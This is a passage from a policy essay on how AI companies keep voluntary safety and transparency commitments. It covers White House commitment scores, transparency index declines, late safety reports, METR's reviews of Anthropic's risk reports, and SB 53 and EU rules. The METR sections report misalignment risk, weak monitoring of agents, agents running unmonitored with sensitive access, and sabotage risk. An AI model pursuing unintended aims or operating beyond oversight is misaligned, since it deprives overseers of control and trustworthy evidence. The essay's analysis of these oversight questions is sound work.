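The third set of promises came from the G7, which agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how organisations were following the code. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, committed to take part, and the first deadline was 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

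The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* records 19 organisations in the first batch of published answers, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records 25 reports in total from the initial round. Because any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI may report, these totals don't show how many of the 13 companies kept their pledge, and uptake can't be calculated. The OECD released a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next review.

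### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, reading its main documents and using an AI search tool to find others. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what it promised.

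The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores can understate what companies do in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Security is the clearest example, since describing a company's defences might help someone get past them. A few signatories hardly develop models and had few weights to protect, so some of the zeros reflect a badly targeted promise.

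The 16 companies could earn a total of 48 points on the three questions about weights, and their 17% average means they earned about eight. If every company had protected its weights but not disclosed it, giving them all full marks would raise the overall average from 53% to roughly 61%. Secrecy about weights therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall, although companies may have kept other promises privately too.

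Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own statements, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice it followed carelessly. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because many signatories might have tested their models and published results anyway.

### The fall in transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly, scoring developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build, test and distribute those models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

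Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition had new questions, for example about how companies acquire training data, and it included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies in both editions still lost about 11 points on average, with Amazon down 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The new questions could account for the small drops at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but Meta's is harder to explain that way.

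Companies also stopped disclosing some things. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Effort also affected the scores. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those prepared their own reports, and they scored considerably higher than the other six, including Anthropic, for which the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Scores improved in 2024 for a similar reason. The researchers had started asking companies for reports, and those companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. This supports the design explanation, since a direct request from someone who would read the answer was enough to get more disclosure.

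The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If silence looked as bad as the theory of unravelling predicts, these companies would have kept publishing until they had little left to hide. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

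### Safety reports that came late

A company can publish a good safety report too late to help people decide whether to use the model, as happened in three well-known cases in 2025.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model |
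| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser wrote that xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

The explanations Google and OpenAI gave to the news site TechCrunch both relied on the definition of a "significant" public release, the only kind covered by the White House commitment to publish reports. A company can decide that an experimental release is not significant, even if a great many people can use it. OpenAI's argument had some basis, because it had already released models that were better at difficult reasoning. But without a report, readers could not check its claim that GPT-4.1 posed no new risks. Makers of nanomaterials had similar freedom to decide whether a product counted as a nanomaterial.

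Grok 4's report came out 42 days after the model was released. If a model stays current for about six months, a delay that long means the report is missing for almost a quarter of the period when it would be most useful.

Governments have also had trouble getting information before models are released. Four developers agreed at a British summit in 2023 to let officials test models before launch. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

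Companies sometimes disclose a problem late because they did not know about it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter against misuse. Anthropic retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk that someone would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

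### What METR could check in October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, is one of the fullest disclosures any AI company has made. It argues, among other things, that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment occurred. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

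The report also contains admissions that a company could easily have left out. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, these include a case in which unrestricted AI agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

Three METR researchers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only the internal version of the report. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence and see what the public version left out, but they could not check the evidence against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all of their conclusions.

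The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to how Anthropic had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is much weaker reassurance than the word "low" suggests, because the main reason for it will stop holding as the models improve.

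Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version changed the reviewers' minds on one important point. Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read all 186 pages carefully would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring.

Earlier reviews found related problems. In March, METR reviewed a version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk that included five passages left out of the public one. It sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) lists the evidence it received. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of the same model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including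 its own tests, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

### More access and more redaction

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. METR used extensive internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models rapidly improve their successors might lose control of them, or leave regulators no time to respond.

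According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

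In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is substantial because an early warning threshold is only useful if the company notices when its models cross it. Readers cannot settle the disagreement from the published evidence.

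Employee-level access therefore allowed a better-informed verdict, but readers had to take more of it on trust. This trade-off is avoidable. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

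### How far AI resembles nanomaterials

Companies that reported nanomaterials described their precautions much more readily than they supplied hazard data. The Hiroshima questionnaire could easily lead to the same imbalance. It covers topics such as risk identification, information security and organisational governance, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. A company could answer every question about its practices without giving any test results. The Seoul frameworks also deal mainly with management, since they set out what a company will do if it finds a danger.

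AI companies usually publish results from tests of what a model can do and what harm it might cause. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

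Outsiders can also collect some of the evidence themselves. METR, for example, has measured the length of task that many of Anthropic's released models can complete. But the hardest questions in METR's reviews were about Anthropic's unreleased models and how well the company monitors its agents, and outsiders can't collect that evidence themselves.

Trade secrets are a more plausible reason for missing hazard data in AI than they were for nanomaterials. If the hazard is that AI speeds up AI research, the best evidence of it is also a guide to doing research faster. Anthropic may have had sound commercial and safety reasons to remove that evidence, since helping every competitor accelerate would add to the danger. An outside evaluator can at least read such evidence without publishing it.

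### Promises that became legal duties

Besides requiring incident reports, California's SB 53 turned parts of the White House and Seoul promises into law. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any significant change within 30 days with reasons;
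- describe in it how they protect unreleased model weights, the subject on which companies scored worst in the White House study;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part that outside evaluators played.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. A company may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it has to say what kind of information it removed and why. The law does not require an outside audit, so a company can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. It also lets the company choose its own tests and thresholds.

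The European Union relies more on disclosure to officials. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a July 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, usually by the time of release. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help others assess or reduce the risks. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, but the Act still binds them.

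By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main AI proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so companies would have the same reason to supply evidence as they do under a pre-market notice. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a draft that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

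### The argument over flexibility

Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting to decide what they publish. Their tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic's best tests of whether models can automate research have "saturated", meaning that models do too well on them for the results to show how capable a new model is. A rule written in 2025 that required those tests would now produce useless results. Publishing some details would also help people steal or misuse a model. And companies release models every few months, while EPA took more than eleven years to go from its first meeting on nanomaterials to a compulsory reporting rule.

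In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to criticism of the company's safety commitments from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, even if other companies did not. He also objected that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework had no binding rules about using models inside the company. Amodei defended both choices as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. He pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53, and argued that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by example.

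Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices, but Calvin's criticism concerns the cases where it decides not to. If a company can rewrite a commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome, nobody else can rely on that commitment. Rivals are also free to ignore a good example, and the fall in transparency scores in 2025 does not suggest that openness was spreading.

The argument for flexibility is mostly about which tests to run. It does little to justify flexibility about when companies publish results or whether they disclose that they have dropped a test. A company with immature results can publish them when it releases the model and explain why it does not trust them.

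### Four tests for a commitment

Anyone reading a new commitment can ask whether it has a deadline, whether its contents are fixed, whether an outsider will check it, and whether there is a known list of who should report.

| | Deadline | Contents | Outside check | Who should report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House | None | Broad topics | None | 16 signatories |
| Seoul | February 2025 | A framework that each company designs | None | 20 signatories |
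| Hiroshima | April 2025 for the first round | A standard questionnaire | None | Any organisation that wishes to |
| SB 53 | Release of the model | Topics set by law | State can fine, but no audit | Companies above a size limit |
| EU code | Usually release of the model | Detailed list | AI Office, and often outside evaluators | Signatories |

A disclosure deadline should depend on an event that the company cannot avoid by calling it something else. "Before anyone outside the company can use the model" is better than "at launch" because it would cover experimental releases. It would still miss models used only inside the company, which were central to METR's reviews in 2026. Companies therefore also need to report on those models on a regular schedule, as Anthropic does in its periodic risk reports.

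Companies can keep the contents of their reports fixed and still change their tests. Suppose a model scores 60 on a company's test one year, and its successor scores 40 on a harder test the next. Readers can't tell whether the danger has grown unless the company also runs the old test on the new model, which would connect the two series of scores. The Transparency Index would have been easier to interpret in 2025 if it had also included scores on the old questions. The same applies to thresholds. Anthropic's August report updated the company's threshold for automated research, and readers need to see how its models compare with both versions.

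Outside checking is most useful when the evaluator can see the underlying records and the company cannot suppress the result. METR's November terms come closer to this than its October terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Since some redaction is unavoidable, the evaluator should always be allowed to say whether its conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see. METR had that right in November, and without it readers would not have known how much was missing.

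A public list of the companies expected to report lets outsiders see which ones have not. METR could count 12 frameworks from the 20 Seoul signatories because the signatories' names were public, but there is no such list to compare the 25 Hiroshima reports against. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which companies SB 53 covers, because coverage depends partly on how much computing power a company used for training. The Transparency Index found that this is among the things companies are least willing to disclose. California could solve this by publishing the names of the companies it considers covered.
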